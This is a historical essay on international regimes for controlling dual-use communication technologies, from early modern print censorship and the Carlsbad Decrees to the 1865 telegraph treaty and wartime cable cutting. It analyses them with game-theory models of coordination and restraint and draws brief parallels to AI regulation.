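# International control of dual-use communication technologies, from printing to AI

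## What a control regime is and how to judge whether one succeeded

Since the sixteenth century, governments have tried to restrict or regulate what crosses their borders in print and by telegraph, telephone, radio, satellite and encrypted message. In the 2020s, some began to discuss doing the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Merchants and newspapers want these technologies, but so do spies, propagandists and armies. That is why governments want rules for them and why they find it hard to agree on those rules.

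Some attempts at international control have worked very well. Rival states have shared telegraph rules since 1865 and radio rules since the early twentieth century. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that now oversees both, held its governing conference in Doha in November 2026. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that the 179 states taking part ended it by consensus. Midway through, they elected an American and a Chinese candidate to the twelve-member board that applies the radio treaty, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

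A 1936 treaty against hostile broadcasting, sponsored by the League of Nations, had the opposite result. The list of parties in the United Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) does not include Germany, Italy, Japan or the United States, and Grandin (1939) wrote in *The Political Use of the Radio* that broadcasting "serves often to incite hatred throughout the world". Since both cases involved radio and many of the same governments signed both sets of rules, the difference must lie in what they promised each other.

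A control regime is the set of shared rules, treaties, bodies and habits by which states limit or order the use of a technology. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that the idea is useful only if regimes are "more than international organizations and less than all international relations". The radio regime, for example, includes the ITU, with its 194 member states and its board, the periodic conferences that revise the rules, and national regulators' habit of notifying a frequency before they use it.

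A dual-use technology serves civilian purposes as well as military, intelligence or propaganda ones. A shortwave transmitter can send a weather bulletin to fishing boats or orders to warships.

Carriage rules govern how operators transmit, price and connect messages, whatever the content. One example is the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of the radio spectrum, which *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (Business News This Week, 2026) mentions among the ITU's main tasks. Content rules govern what people may print, send or broadcast. The 1936 convention consisted largely of content rules. In Article 3, governments undertook to stop any broadcast likely to harm international understanding through statements that the people responsible knew, or ought to have known, were incorrect (League of Nations, 1937).

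Roughly speaking, states can agree on rules for communication infrastructure but not for content. To explain why, it helps to ask what a government gains by breaking a rule once everyone has signed it. Two simple game-theory models make the answer precise.

### Choosing a frequency plan

The two states, North and South, must each pick a plan for dividing up radio frequencies along their common border. Plan A suits the transmitters North has already built, and plan B suits South's. If they pick different plans, their stations interfere with each other and neither state gains anything. In each cell of the table, the first number is North's gain and the second is South's.

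| | South picks plan A | South picks plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **North picks plan A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **North picks plan B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If North and South have settled on plan A, South gets 2. It would prefer the 3 it would get if both used plan B, but it gets 0 if it switches alone. North already has its preferred plan, so it has even less reason to switch. The same is true of plan B, with the roles reversed. This is a coordination problem, in which states gain by following the same rule and, once they have settled on one, none gains by breaking it.

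Such an agreement enforces itself in the strict sense that Stein defined. Breaking the rule immediately harms the rule-breaker, without any response from the others. A driver who ignores a traffic light risks an immediate collision, whether or not police are present. A station that leaves the agreed plan loses its own listeners, and it can hardly hide the breach.

None of this settles which plan to choose. Suppose North and South cannot talk, and each leans towards its own favourite. With these payoffs, the only point at which neither gains by leaning more or less is when each picks its own plan three times in five. They then choose the same plan only 12 times in 25, and each averages 1.2. The disappointed state would get 2 under either agreed plan, so a conference is worth attending even for a government that expects to lose the argument.

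Arguments of this kind are distributional conflicts. All the parties would gain from any of several agreements, but they dispute which to choose because each favours a different party. These disputes can be bitter. Stein's notes on the 1979 world radio conference cite press coverage headlined "Scramble for the Waves". When China and the United States both offered to host the 2027 conference, the ITU Council chose Shanghai in June 2025 by 25 votes to 17, according to Communications Daily's *ITU Council Opts for a Shanghai WRC-27* (2025). As a state in North's or South's position would, the United States kept taking part after losing, and in November 2026 it won a Council seat for the next four years.

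### Restraint and racing

Suppose North and South are each deciding whether to hold back from something that hurts the other, such as a weapon or propaganda aimed at the other's population.

| | South restrains | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **North races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South holds back, North gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If South races, North gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. North therefore gets one more by racing, whatever South does. The same is true for South, so both race and end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. In technology control it is a restraint problem, a situation in which all gain if all hold back, but each gains more by cheating while the others hold back. Signing a treaty changes none of the numbers in the table, so each side still has the same reason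 to race.

A penalty does change them. Suppose a cheat loses F if the other side finds out, which happens with probability p. Cheating on a partner who restrains now brings 4 − pF on average, against 3 for restraint, so restraint does at least as well only when pF is at least 1. If discovery is certain, a penalty of 1 is enough. If inspectors catch one cheat in two, the penalty must be 2, and if they catch one in ten, it must be 10. Because the expected loss is zero if either p or F is zero, restraint agreements need both penalties and verification (the means by which parties find out whether others are keeping an agreement).

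When North cheats, it gains 1 and South loses 3. The penalty has to outweigh North's gain of 1, and its size has nothing to do with fairness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that, in general, a punishment must take from the violator at least as much as the violation could bring, however much the victim has lost.

No court can fine a great power, so the usual penalty for cheating is the loss of the agreement itself. Suppose the game repeats every year, each state values next year's gain at a fraction d of this year's, and both return to racing permanently once either discovers cheating. A state that cheats gains 4 a year until it is discovered after k years, and 1 a year afterwards. Its average gain, with the same discounting, is 4 − 3dᵏ, compared with a steady 3 for restraint. Restraint is at least as good as cheating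 when dᵏ is at least one third. If d is 0.8, restraint is better when cheating would be discovered within four years, but a state that can hide its programme for five years gains more by cheating.

Scholars disagree about how far states can rely on this mechanism. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a case where it plausibly works: the United States and the Soviet Union could leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in return. Stein was more doubtful, arguing that states can perish and so cannot count on an endless series of rounds. Stein also argued that the stakes in international politics are usually high enough that fear of being left with nothing drives states to race unless a formal agreement stops them.

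Two arms treaties show what happens when the chance of detection or of an effective response is close to zero. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors revealed it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to over-reliance on states' own reports. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, both detection and response were weak. Downs and colleagues recount that the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and when American officials knew of or suspected one, domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

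### Where the two games meet

Stein classified real regimes by the game-theoretic problem each addressed. Radio and air-traffic conventions dealt with coordination, while the nuclear arms talks between Washington and Moscow and the coffee producers' market-sharing deals dealt with restraint. Snidal (1985) similarly argued in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* that the two problems call for different institutions, but presented the models as complements.

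Fearon objects that governments almost never face just one of these problems. A treaty can always be written in many ways, so states must first bargain over which version to adopt, as in the frequency game, and then keep each other to it, as in the racing game. Only a few agreements, such as air-traffic guidelines, need little enforcement once states have settled on them. His objection counts against sorting each technology under one heading, and against the debate over which problem is more common, in which, Fearon reports, Stephen Krasner argued for coordination.

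Fearon also argued that an agreement both sides expect to last is easier to enforce, because a cheater has more to lose, but harder to reach. In the frequency game, if the plan will run for three years, South gets 6 by accepting plan A at once and also 6 by holding out for a year and then getting plan B, so waiting gains nothing. If the plan will run for twenty years, accepting A brings 40, while holding out for six years and then getting B for fourteen brings 42. South can therefore rationally endure six years of interference on the airwaves if it is sure that North will then give way.

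The distinction between coordination and restraint works best when applied to individual rules, since one treaty can contain both kinds. The sensible way to classify a clause is to ask what a state would gain by quietly ignoring it.

### Four tests of success

A control regime's success should be judged by whether the main powers joined, whether they behaved differently from how they would have without it, whether the rules covered military use, and whether the rules survived a crisis or a war. Diplomats tend to call a regime successful if it exists and nobody has denounced it, which is too easy a standard.

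The main powers are the states that could each defeat the purpose of the rules alone, and which states these are depends on the technology. Their absence matters more for restraint than for coordination. An outsider that transmits on a different frequency plan also ruins its own reception, so it has a reason to join, whereas an outsider to a restraint agreement gets a payoff of 4 while the members who comply get 0. A regime can still exist without every state taking part. Stein points out that scholars call the mid-nineteenth century the era of free trade although the United States and Russia did not participate.

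The best guide to whether a regime changed behaviour is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Compliance figures cannot show this, because states can easily comply with a treaty that requires little of them. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. Several arms control agreements were similarly easy for both sides to comply with. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing numbers when the United States was building none, and its successor, SALT II, left room for the number of such missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent by 1985.

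Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the position at the time of signing, or the trend before it, as a baseline, and admit that either estimate is crude. Such estimates can also give a treaty too much credit. The deep cuts in nuclear arms at the end of the Cold War, for example, came as the Soviet political system was collapsing, so they may not have been due to treaties alone. Carriage rules should instead be compared with the confusion that states would have put up with (the 1.2 of the frequency game), or with whatever patchwork of bilateral deals they would have made.

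The question about military use arises because dual-use technologies invite a bargain in which governments regulate civilian traffic together and leave their armed forces largely outside the rules. A treaty clause that does this is a military exemption. The preamble to the ITU constitution recognises the "sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication", and Article 48 is meant to preserve the greatest possible freedom for military radio. Kratos' *ITU moves to pierce invisibility cloak of military satellite networks* describes how governments have used Article 48. When other states suspected that a registered satellite network had missed its deadline for entering service, the responsible government could invoke Article 48 instead of proving that it had a satellite transmitting on the registered frequencies. Enforcing the deadline is a small restraint problem inside a coordination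 regime, and the exemption removes the means of verifying compliance. According to the same account, the ITU's radio board has begun to challenge this practice.

Survival needs a separate test because a crisis can change the payoffs. The frequency plan enforces itself only while North values clear channels for itself more than disrupting South's. If war makes silencing South worth 4 to North, more than the 3 it gets from plan A, North will leave the plan. Rules may also survive in part. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep observing the numerical limits, but, as Wasil and colleagues note, each was now far less able to confirm that the other did.

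A regime can pass some of these tests and fail others. The SALT agreements included both superpowers and covered only military hardware, yet they changed little. The Washington treaty required much more of its members, and they never brought violations under control. Results on the different tests are also connected, because governments choose which treaties to write and prefer ones they can keep. Joining is easy when a treaty exempts the armed forces or requires nothing new. Full membership is therefore weak evidence of success until one knows what the treaty required of its members.

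## Printing and cross-border censorship, 1450s to 1848

Printing gave European rulers their first chance to control a technology of mass communication, though some began by encouraging it. The Spanish crown welcomed the press in 1477 and exempted printers from tax three years later. But in 1486, about three decades after Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, the city's archbishop set up a censorship commission, the first of its kind according to Wilke (2013). A year later a papal bull required approval before printing, and Castile adopted the same rule in 1502.

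Nearly all the later measures were also content rules, and across borders they gave rulers the incentives of the racing game. A prince profited when his printers sold works that a neighboring prince had banned, while the neighbor had to deal with the resulting trouble.

### Licences, guilds and the Index

A censor can stop a book before printing by withholding a signature, but once it is printed, officials have to find every copy. The assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states under an elected emperor, therefore decreed in 1529 that an official censor must approve every text before printing. From 1530 each work had to carry the publisher's name and place. In 1570 the assembly confined presses to imperial cities, princes' seats and university towns, and made printers swear an oath to obey. Wilke takes these repeated additions as a sign that the earlier rules were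 not working. The emperor left enforcement to the territorial princes, who belonged to rival churches, and a printer could sometimes publish in one territory what another had forbidden.

England had a single crown, which enforced censorship through the printers' guild. In 1557 Mary I chartered the guild, the Stationers' Company, and charged it with supervising the trade and granting privileges within it. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, gave it further licensing powers by decree. Guild members had a financial reason to enforce the rules, since a printer with the exclusive right to a title lost sales to anyone who printed it without permission. The system collapsed in the revolution of the early 1640s, and Parliament soon took up censorship itself. Pre-publication censorship ended in 1695, when Parliament let the Printing Act lapse. Governments then turned to prosecutions for seditious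 libel, a stamp duty and payments to friendly journalists.

The Catholic Church's Index of forbidden books had a much wider reach. Wilke dates it to 1557, and Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Banned books and censorship*, the text of a 2023 lecture, dates the first published edition to 1559. It covered all the works of some authors, single works or parts of works by others, and anonymous writings. Rome kept the list current for four centuries and dropped it in 1966, but local bishops and committees had to apply it.

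The rulers of Bavaria, a Catholic duchy, wanted the bans to work, but enforcement was uneven. In 1569 the duke's religious tribunal questioned 150 suspects in Munich and found banned books in more than twenty households. Searches elsewhere in the duchy were less successful. Customs officers were overworked, noble and church estates had exemptions, and penalties stayed low. The clerical council responsible for the book trade mostly checked book fair catalogues, in which sellers did not list forbidden titles. The council was in effect relying on sellers to report themselves, the same weakness that later undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1781 the traveller Friedrich Nicolai visited Banz Abbey in Franconia and found its cupboard of forbidden books standing open.

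### The Frankfurt fair and the Dutch presses

Emperors could check books from many territories at once at the Frankfurt fair, which made it a chokepoint, a scarce input or route whose owner can deny the technology to others. The Archbishop of Mainz appointed the first book commissar there in 1569, choosing him from a Catholic monastery in a city whose council was Lutheran. According to Kawohl's *Commentary on Imperial Privilege for Arnolt Schlick*, the emperor named his own commissar for the 1579 fair, and the post ran all year from 1597. Publishers then had to hand over a full list of their books, with copies, before they could open their stalls. The copies went to the imperial court council in Vienna.

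According to Wilke, the commission could check only whether a censor had authorised a book. On paper, then, a book was in order even if the censor who passed it served a lenient prince.

The emperor could also grant a privilege, which protected a book against reprinting for a term of years, and could withdraw it. Like the Stationers' monopoly, this gave publishers a reason to comply. But Kawohl reports that fewer than 1 percent of the books produced in the imperial lands between 1501 and 1806 carried a privilege, and apparently only the publishers of those books regularly delivered copies. Publishers without privileges had little to lose by disobeying. Some advertised privileges that they did not hold, so in 1608 Rudolf II ordered publishers to print the full text of any privilege they claimed at the front of the book, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on the 'Books Constitution' of Emperor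 Rudolf II*. Emperors issued similar mandates in 1662 and 1685.

Dutch printers profited from other countries' bans. They worked under comparatively liberal rules and printed books that the French authorities had forbidden, sometimes under false imprints. The best-known false imprint was "Pierre Marteau" of Cologne, a fictitious publisher.

The French crown made supervision at home fairly easy by concentrating the trade in Paris and, from 1571, requiring a royal privilege for every text. It never stopped forbidden texts from coming in from abroad, and by the mid-eighteenth century its chief censor, Malesherbes, no longer wanted to. Because the trade was worth money, a practice called tacit permission let printers quietly produce some forbidden texts in France and import others. The crown allowed this even though it had many censors; historians have identified 367 by name for the years 1742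 to 1789.

### Complaints to the neighbours

Rulers also asked neighboring governments to silence printers. Wilke reports that foreign princes complained to German rulers about disparaging newspaper reports, and that no ruler wanted a quarrel over a newspaper. Such pressure worked best when the complainant was dangerous. In 1810 and 1811 Prussia, though officially independent, suppressed the writer Heinrich von Kleist's *Berliner Abendblätter* because it was eager not to annoy Napoleon. In 1806 Napoleon had personally ordered the execution of a Nuremberg bookseller, Johann Philipp Palm, for publishing a pamphlet on Germany's humiliation.

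A weaker threat could backfire. In 1847 Prussia pressed the government of Baden to try the Mannheim publisher Heinrich Hoff for treason over a songbook with anti-monarchical lyrics. The jury acquitted Hoff, and the publicity helped bookshops in Prussian towns such as Magdeburg and Breslau sell the songbook.

### The Carlsbad Decrees

The most ambitious attempt at joint censorship came from the German Confederation, the league of 38 states that succeeded the Empire after Napoleon's defeat. Its founding act of 1815 had promised common rules on press freedom. In October 1818, a report to its Federal Assembly, the standing conference of the members' envoys in Frankfurt, found that about a third of the states already punished abuses through the courts after publication, while the rest censored beforehand.

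In March 1819 the student Carl Ludwig Sand stabbed August von Kotzebue, a playwright in Russian service, to death. Austria's leading statesman, Clemens von Metternich, used the alarm to convene ministers at Carlsbad in August. Kreutzmann (2022) describes the procedure in *Föderative Ordnung und nationale Integration im Deutschen Bund 1816–1848*, a history of the German Confederation's committees. Only ten states took part, all chosen by Austria and Prussia. The Confederation's Assembly received the drafts on 16 September and adopted them on 20 September, too quickly for envoys to get instructions from home. The official minutes recorded a unanimous vote, while reservations were entered in a secret protocol.

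German History in Documents and Images' *Carlsbad Decrees* gives the press law in English. No daily paper, periodical or work of up to 20 printed sheets (320 pages) could go to press in any member state of the German Confederation without prior official approval. Longer books stayed under each state's own law. Each state answered to the Confederation for what its censors let through. If a government felt injured by a publication in another state and diplomacy failed, it could complain to the Confederation's Assembly, which had to investigate. The Assembly could also suppress a publication on its own initiative, with no appeal, and the government concerned had to carry out the order. The editor of a suppressed periodical could not edit a similar one anywhere in the Confederation for five years.

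The law thus turned the old diplomatic complaint into a legal claim that a common body could hear. It also targeted the loophole that printers had used for three centuries, printing in a more lenient neighbouring state.

Nothing happened for four years, and the committee meant to supervise the press lost its members one by one until only Württemberg's envoy, Karl August von Wangenheim, remained. In March 1823 a Württemberg newspaper, *Der Teutsche Beobachter*, wrote that the Confederation's commission for investigating subversion had achieved nothing in three years and seemed keen to prolong its own existence. The commission's president complained, but asked only that the censor be reprimanded.

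Metternich's envoy, Joachim von Münch, who chaired the Assembly, wanted much more. He and three like-minded colleagues joined the committee, and he spread the view that members should not sit in cases about their own states. Wangenheim stayed away, still expecting a reprimand. On 30 May the committee proposed a complete ban, and Münch pushed it through in the same session. Württemberg carried out the ban under protest. Wangenheim declared that his government had accepted the 1819 laws out of respect for other governments' judgement, though it had felt no need for them itself.

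The Assembly extended the laws indefinitely in 1824, and the committee became inactive again until the French revolution of July 1830 alarmed the German courts. Kreutzmann counts 25 federal sanctions between 1819 and 1848, 18 of them from 1831 to 1833. Seven affected Württemberg, and three each affected Baden and Bavaria. His breakdown by state has no entry for Austria or Prussia.

Southern governments were slow to cooperate. In November 1831 the Assembly banned *Das Konstitutionelle Deutschland*, a German paper published in Strasbourg, France, where the press law did not strictly apply. Bavaria agreed only so far as its own constitution allowed. The paper reappeared as *Deutschland* under a new editor, and in December the Assembly extended the ban to any successor, whatever its name. Bavaria, Württemberg and Electoral Hesse abstained.

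The Assembly suppressed three more journals in March 1832, two of them from the Bavarian Rhineland, and The Spectator reported that Bavaria had complied "after some delay". Baden had abolished censorship by its own law in January 1832, but a federal decree effectively ended that law within months. In July, The Spectator reported, the Assembly barred German-language political works of under twenty sheets from entering any member state without its government's consent.

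The system ended with the revolution of 1848. As unrest spread across the German states in March, governments sought guarantees that printers would not abuse their freedom, but they could no longer restrain the press. The Assembly repealed the press law on 2 April. The laws had depended on member states' willingness to police their own subjects, and that spring few governments could have done so even if willing. A weaker federal code in 1854 required printers and publishers to obtain licences and post financial deposits, but it did not restore pre-publication censorship, and several states never put it into their own law.

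### Cinar's lessons from England

In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Cinar (2025) identifies four patterns in English press law from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright act of 1710. Regulators supported printing at first and constrained it once it threatened their interests. The rules came out of dealings between interest groups, and the balance depended on whether those groups pursued separate aims or formed an alliance. Once the crown and the Stationers' Company had allied, only outside disruption, such as the upheavals of the seventeenth century, corrected the arrangement. Economic power had the most influence on the outcome throughout the period.

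Cinar draws two lessons for regulating technology, particularly AI. People without money and a direct stake in a technology are unlikely to influence its rules. A wide range of groups must therefore help make those rules, or the result may be monopoly and censorship like that under the Stationers. According to McGill University, Cinar hopes to develop the work into a historically grounded framework for policymakers.

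Cinar notes that AI operates at a scale, speed and complexity without direct historical parallel, and uses the English case to identify recurring patterns rather than to prescribe policy. The study leaves aside how consistently early modern authorities enforced their laws, so it provides evidence about who writes the rules but little about whether they worked. It also covers a single kingdom, so the problem that defeated the emperors, a rival government that disagreed with them, hardly arises.

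### Did the presses defeat control?

Arguments about AI often cite printing. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes Elon Musk's warning that AI is "summoning the demon" alongside a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, who told his flock, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." Few European rulers tried to root out printing, so its survival does not show that control was futile, although that lesson is often drawn. Rulers wanted presses, and the question is how far they managed to control what was printed.

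Print controls certainly gave rulers time, which was most of what a prince wanted if he hoped to keep his throne for life. Pre-publication censorship ended in England in 1695 but lasted in the German states until 1848. John Milton's *Areopagitica*, an English plea for a free press, appeared in 1644 but was not published in French until 1788 or in German until 1851. Lack of interest may explain part of that lag, so the German newspapers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries are better evidence. They printed mostly foreign news and very little about domestic politics, which Wilke attributes at least partly to censorship.

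Censorship could succeed locally where presses were few and printers had something to lose. Bavaria's only printing towns were Munich and Ingolstadt, so its censors could easily watch what the duchy produced, though pedlars still brought in pamphlets from elsewhere. The Stationers' Company enforced the English crown's censorship because it profited from doing so.

Lasting suppression was much rarer. Governments could shut down a newspaper, as Metternich's envoy did, and ruin its editor. But they were bad at keeping an idea out once a press beyond their reach had a reason to print it. An imperial ban in 1521, for example, did not stop Luther's writings. Encryption later posed the same difficulty, because governments cannot take back knowledge that people have already copied. Still, the historical record understates the effect of censorship, because historians can count the forbidden books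 that circulated but not the books that authors never dared to write. Even in the German case, I think censorship was often evaded but not futile, and was worth having for the people who ran it.

The Carlsbad system came closest of these arrangements to a modern control regime, but it meets the four tests unevenly. The main German powers were members and ran it. Its membership did not include France or Switzerland, where exiled Germans founded newspapers in Strasbourg, Paris and Zürich. The Assembly could ban those papers within the Confederation, but it had no power over the governments that let them print.

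The report of October 1818 provides the kind of baseline that Downs and colleagues recommend for judging whether the law changed states' behaviour. About two thirds of the members already censored before publication, so the law required little change from them. It required a great deal from the remaining third, and Württemberg closed a paper that it would have preferred to leave alone. The count of 25 sanctions is harder to interpret, because a decade with few sanctions could mean either that national censors were doing their job or that nobody in Frankfurt was checking.

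Printing had no separate military form, and the nearest equivalent was government propaganda. The press law left approval to each state's authorities, so a government could approve its own pamphlets. In principle it still had to answer for them if they injured another member state, but sanctions fell on the smaller states and never on the two powers strong enough to ignore the Assembly.

After the revolutions of 1830, frightened governments tightened the censorship system because they saw the press as the threat and their monarchs were still in power. In 1848 revolution threatened the governments themselves, and the common rules collapsed within a few weeks.

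## Telegraph and telephone networks, 1865 to 2012

The German governments that lost control of the press in 1848 soon acquired a communication network of their own. In most of continental Europe, the state built the electric telegraph, opened it to paying customers around 1850 and employed the clerks who sent the messages. Rulers therefore no longer needed a guild or a book commissar to monitor or stop messages.

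At first, telegraph lines stopped at the border. At Strasbourg, where the French lines met those of Baden, a French clerk wrote out each eastbound telegram and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on over the German network. Each border added a copy, a chance of error and a charge. Joining the lines would remove the copying, but only if clerks on both sides used the same code and equipment, kept compatible hours and knew how to divide the customer's payment. No government gained by choosing differently from its neighbours, so this was a coordination problem, although governments also argued over money.

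Before European states reached a joint agreement on telegraph traffic, neighbours made agreements in small groups. Prussia and Austria agreed to connect their lines in 1849, and the next year they formed a telegraph union with Bavaria and Saxony at Dresden. The Dresden treaty, in the English text on CircleID, required all of a government's stations to keep the mean time of its capital. France and its neighbours formed a second group, and from 1858 the Brussels and Berne conventions governed most traffic between European states.

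By 1865 France considered both conventions out of date. *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), an account in the ITU's journal, describes how the French government invited the other European powers to negotiate a single treaty. France left out only Britain, where private companies ran the telegraph. Delegates worked through a French draft in sixteen meetings, with one vote for each state, and twenty states signed the result on 17 May 1865.

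The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, told delegates to the 1865 International Telegraph Conference in Paris that they had met as "a veritable Peace Congress", since wars often began in misunderstandings that quick messages could clear up. Five years later the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, shortened a telegram from Ems so that it read as an insult to France and gave it to the newspapers. France then declared war, as he had wanted.

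### What the treaty settled

The central provision of the 1865 Paris telegraph convention set the same rate for every telegram sent between the same two countries by the same route, wherever in those countries it started and ended. Previously, the charge had depended on how many distance zones a telegram crossed. The basic charge covered twenty words, and each additional ten words or part of ten added half the basic charge. ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)* contains the French text.

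The governments then had to share the money. Each state had a terminal charge for telegrams sent from or to its territory and could claim a transit charge for those that passed through. Suppose that for a telegram from Paris to St Petersburg France was due 3 francs, Prussia 2 for transit and Russia 5. The Paris office collected 10 francs, kept 3 and credited Prussia with 7. Prussia kept 2 and credited Russia with 5. Each state dealt only with its neighbours, drew up accounts monthly and paid the balance every quarter. To save work, two neighbours could count the telegrams that crossed their border and multiply by an average charge per telegram.

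Each government chose how to route telegrams, but the customer paid the price of the cheapest route. If an office used a more expensive one, it paid the difference. The rule needed no inspectors, because a state that diverted traffic lost money on each telegram, and the neighbouring state that received it had a record of the transaction.

Much of the rest of the agreement dealt with engineering. The signatories adopted Samuel Morse's apparatus "provisionally", promised thicker direct wires between the busiest cities so that intermediate offices would not have to handle the traffic, and fixed opening hours. State telegrams had priority, then the telegraph service's own messages, then private ones.

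Governments with awkward geography got exceptions to the uniform tariff. Russia would attend only if it could charge different rates across its territory. Prussia could charge different rates on either side of the river Weser, and Turkey reserved its position on its Asian lines. The conference readily accepted these terms because the other members valued a uniform tariff with a few exceptions far more than a network that stopped at the Russian border.

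The treaty also encouraged outsiders to join. Any state could join on request and leave on a year's notice. Members agreed to impose the rules on private companies as far as they could, and companies that refused lost access to the common tariff. Members could also make special arrangements among themselves on any matter that did not concern the rest. This clause became very important once the internet arrived.

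Britain joined the International Telegraph Union in 1871, after nationalising its inland telegraphs. The United States, where private companies ran the telegraphs, stayed outside the telegraph treaties for decades, but its companies connected with the European network and largely followed its practices. The country's absence did the regime little harm, because a company that ignored the common procedures would have lost customers.

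The treaty survived an early crisis. It took effect on 1 January 1866, and that June Prussia and Italy went to war with Austria. Prussia annexed Hanover, one of the signatories. The members still met in Vienna in 1868, on the date the treaty had set, and founded a permanent office in Berne to administer the rules.

### The right to stop a telegram

Two articles of the 1865 treaty let governments restrict telegraph traffic. Under Article 19, a government could stop any private telegram that seemed "dangereuse pour la sécurité de l'État" (dangerous to the security of the state), or that offended against its laws, public order or morals. It had to tell the sender at once. Offices at either end or along the route could stop a telegram, and the sender could appeal only to the central telegraph administration of the state that had stopped it. Under Article 20, a government could suspend international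 service indefinitely, either entirely or only for certain lines or kinds of message, provided that it informed the other members.

These clauses let a government join the treaty while giving up almost no power over its own subjects, although Article 4 recognised everyone's right to use the international telegraph. Tsarist Russia and republican Switzerland could share a telegraph code because neither had to accept the other's idea of a permissible message. Unlike the Carlsbad Decrees, the treaty did not require any government to suppress anything on another's behalf.

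When the members rewrote the treaty at St Petersburg in 1875, they kept both powers. They moved prices and procedures into separate regulations, which telegraph officials could revise without a new treaty, and the short political text then stood until 1932. Both powers remain in Articles 34 and 35 of the present ITU constitution, but one safeguard has weakened since 1865. A government that stops a telegram must still notify the office that sent it, unless the notice itself might endanger the state.

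In Article 5 the members promised to take every measure needed to keep messages secret. This rule worked less well than the rules on prices because a state could gain by quietly ignoring it. A government had to pay if it misrouted a telegram, but it could copy one for its intelligence service without leaving a trace in the accounts. The right to stop dangerous messages also implied that someone was reading them, and offices had to keep copies for at least a year.

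Senders could protect their messages with codes. States could always use cipher for their own telegrams, but private customers could use it only between two countries that both allowed it. A country that banned private cipher at home could not apply the ban to messages in transit. Cipher was expensive because every five characters counted as a word and the sender had to pay for a registered telegram. The receiving office telegraphed the entire text of a registered telegram back for checking, which alone doubled the price.

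### Submarine cables in war

The telegraph treaties dealt with messages, but by the 1880s ships' anchors and fishing gear were breaking the undersea cables that carried them. In 1884 more than two dozen states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, signed the *International Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraphic Cables* in Paris. It made breaking a cable on the high seas, deliberately or through negligence, a punishable offence, and required ships to keep their distance from vessels working on a cable. Under Article VIII, the courts of the offender's ship's country tried the case.

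The peacetime rules were easy to accept because nobody gained when a careless fishing boat damaged a cable. In wartime, a navy could gain a great deal by cutting its enemy's cables, so protecting them would have required belligerents to refrain from an effective tactic. Article XV instead left belligerents' freedom of action untouched, and the British delegate declared that in wartime his government would treat cables as if the convention did not exist. The radio treaties soon gave armed forces similar freedom, in peacetime as well.

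The United States used that freedom in its war with Spain in 1898. In May, American sailors in open boats cut two cables off Cienfuegos in Cuba under heavy fire from the shore. At Manila, Commodore George Dewey asked the Spanish governor to let him use the cable to Hong Kong and cut it when the governor refused. This left Dewey without a telegraph link too, so his report of his victory on 1 May went to Hong Kong by ship, arriving on 7 May. The British company that owned the Manila cable sought compensation, but an arbitration tribunal rejected its claim in 1923, accepting that cutting the cable had been a legitimate act of war.

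Britain was better placed than any other country to benefit from the lack of rules. British companies owned well over half of the world's submarine cables in the 1890s. They also made most of the cable and owned most of the ships that could lay or repair it. In 1902 a cable across the Pacific completed the All-Red Line, a route around the world that touched land only on British territory and was named after the empire's colour on maps. British planners estimated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the British Isles.

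The telegraph cable network gave Britain a chokepoint that was much harder to avoid than the Frankfurt book fair. In an essay on the network, Reddy attributes British leverage to high building costs, scarce complements such as landing rights and repair ships, and the advantage of joining a network that everyone else already used. On this account, Britain governed more through routing, prices and censorship decisions than through treaties. The treaties also helped by recognising in advance its right to suspend service and stop private messages.

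Britain had gained experience in cable censorship during the South African War of 1899 to 1902, when its censors at Aden and on the African coast held up or refused coded telegrams, which infuriated French and German merchants. In the first hours of war, on 5 August 1914, the British cable ship *Alert* cut the five German cables that ran down the English Channel. German cruisers later attacked the British cable stations at Fanning Island in the Pacific and on the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean, but the British network had enough spare routes to survive the damage. An Australian warship caught the cruiser *Emden* during the Cocos raid and destroyed it.

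Messages to and from Germany now had to go by radio, which anyone could hear, or by cables that other countries controlled. Censors in London and at stations across the British Empire read private telegrams and at first refused nearly all those in code. They later readmitted some commercial codes because the ban was hurting British trade. Neutrals complained, but most had no other route. They also had little legal basis for complaint, because the international regulations allowed governments to suspend part of the service.

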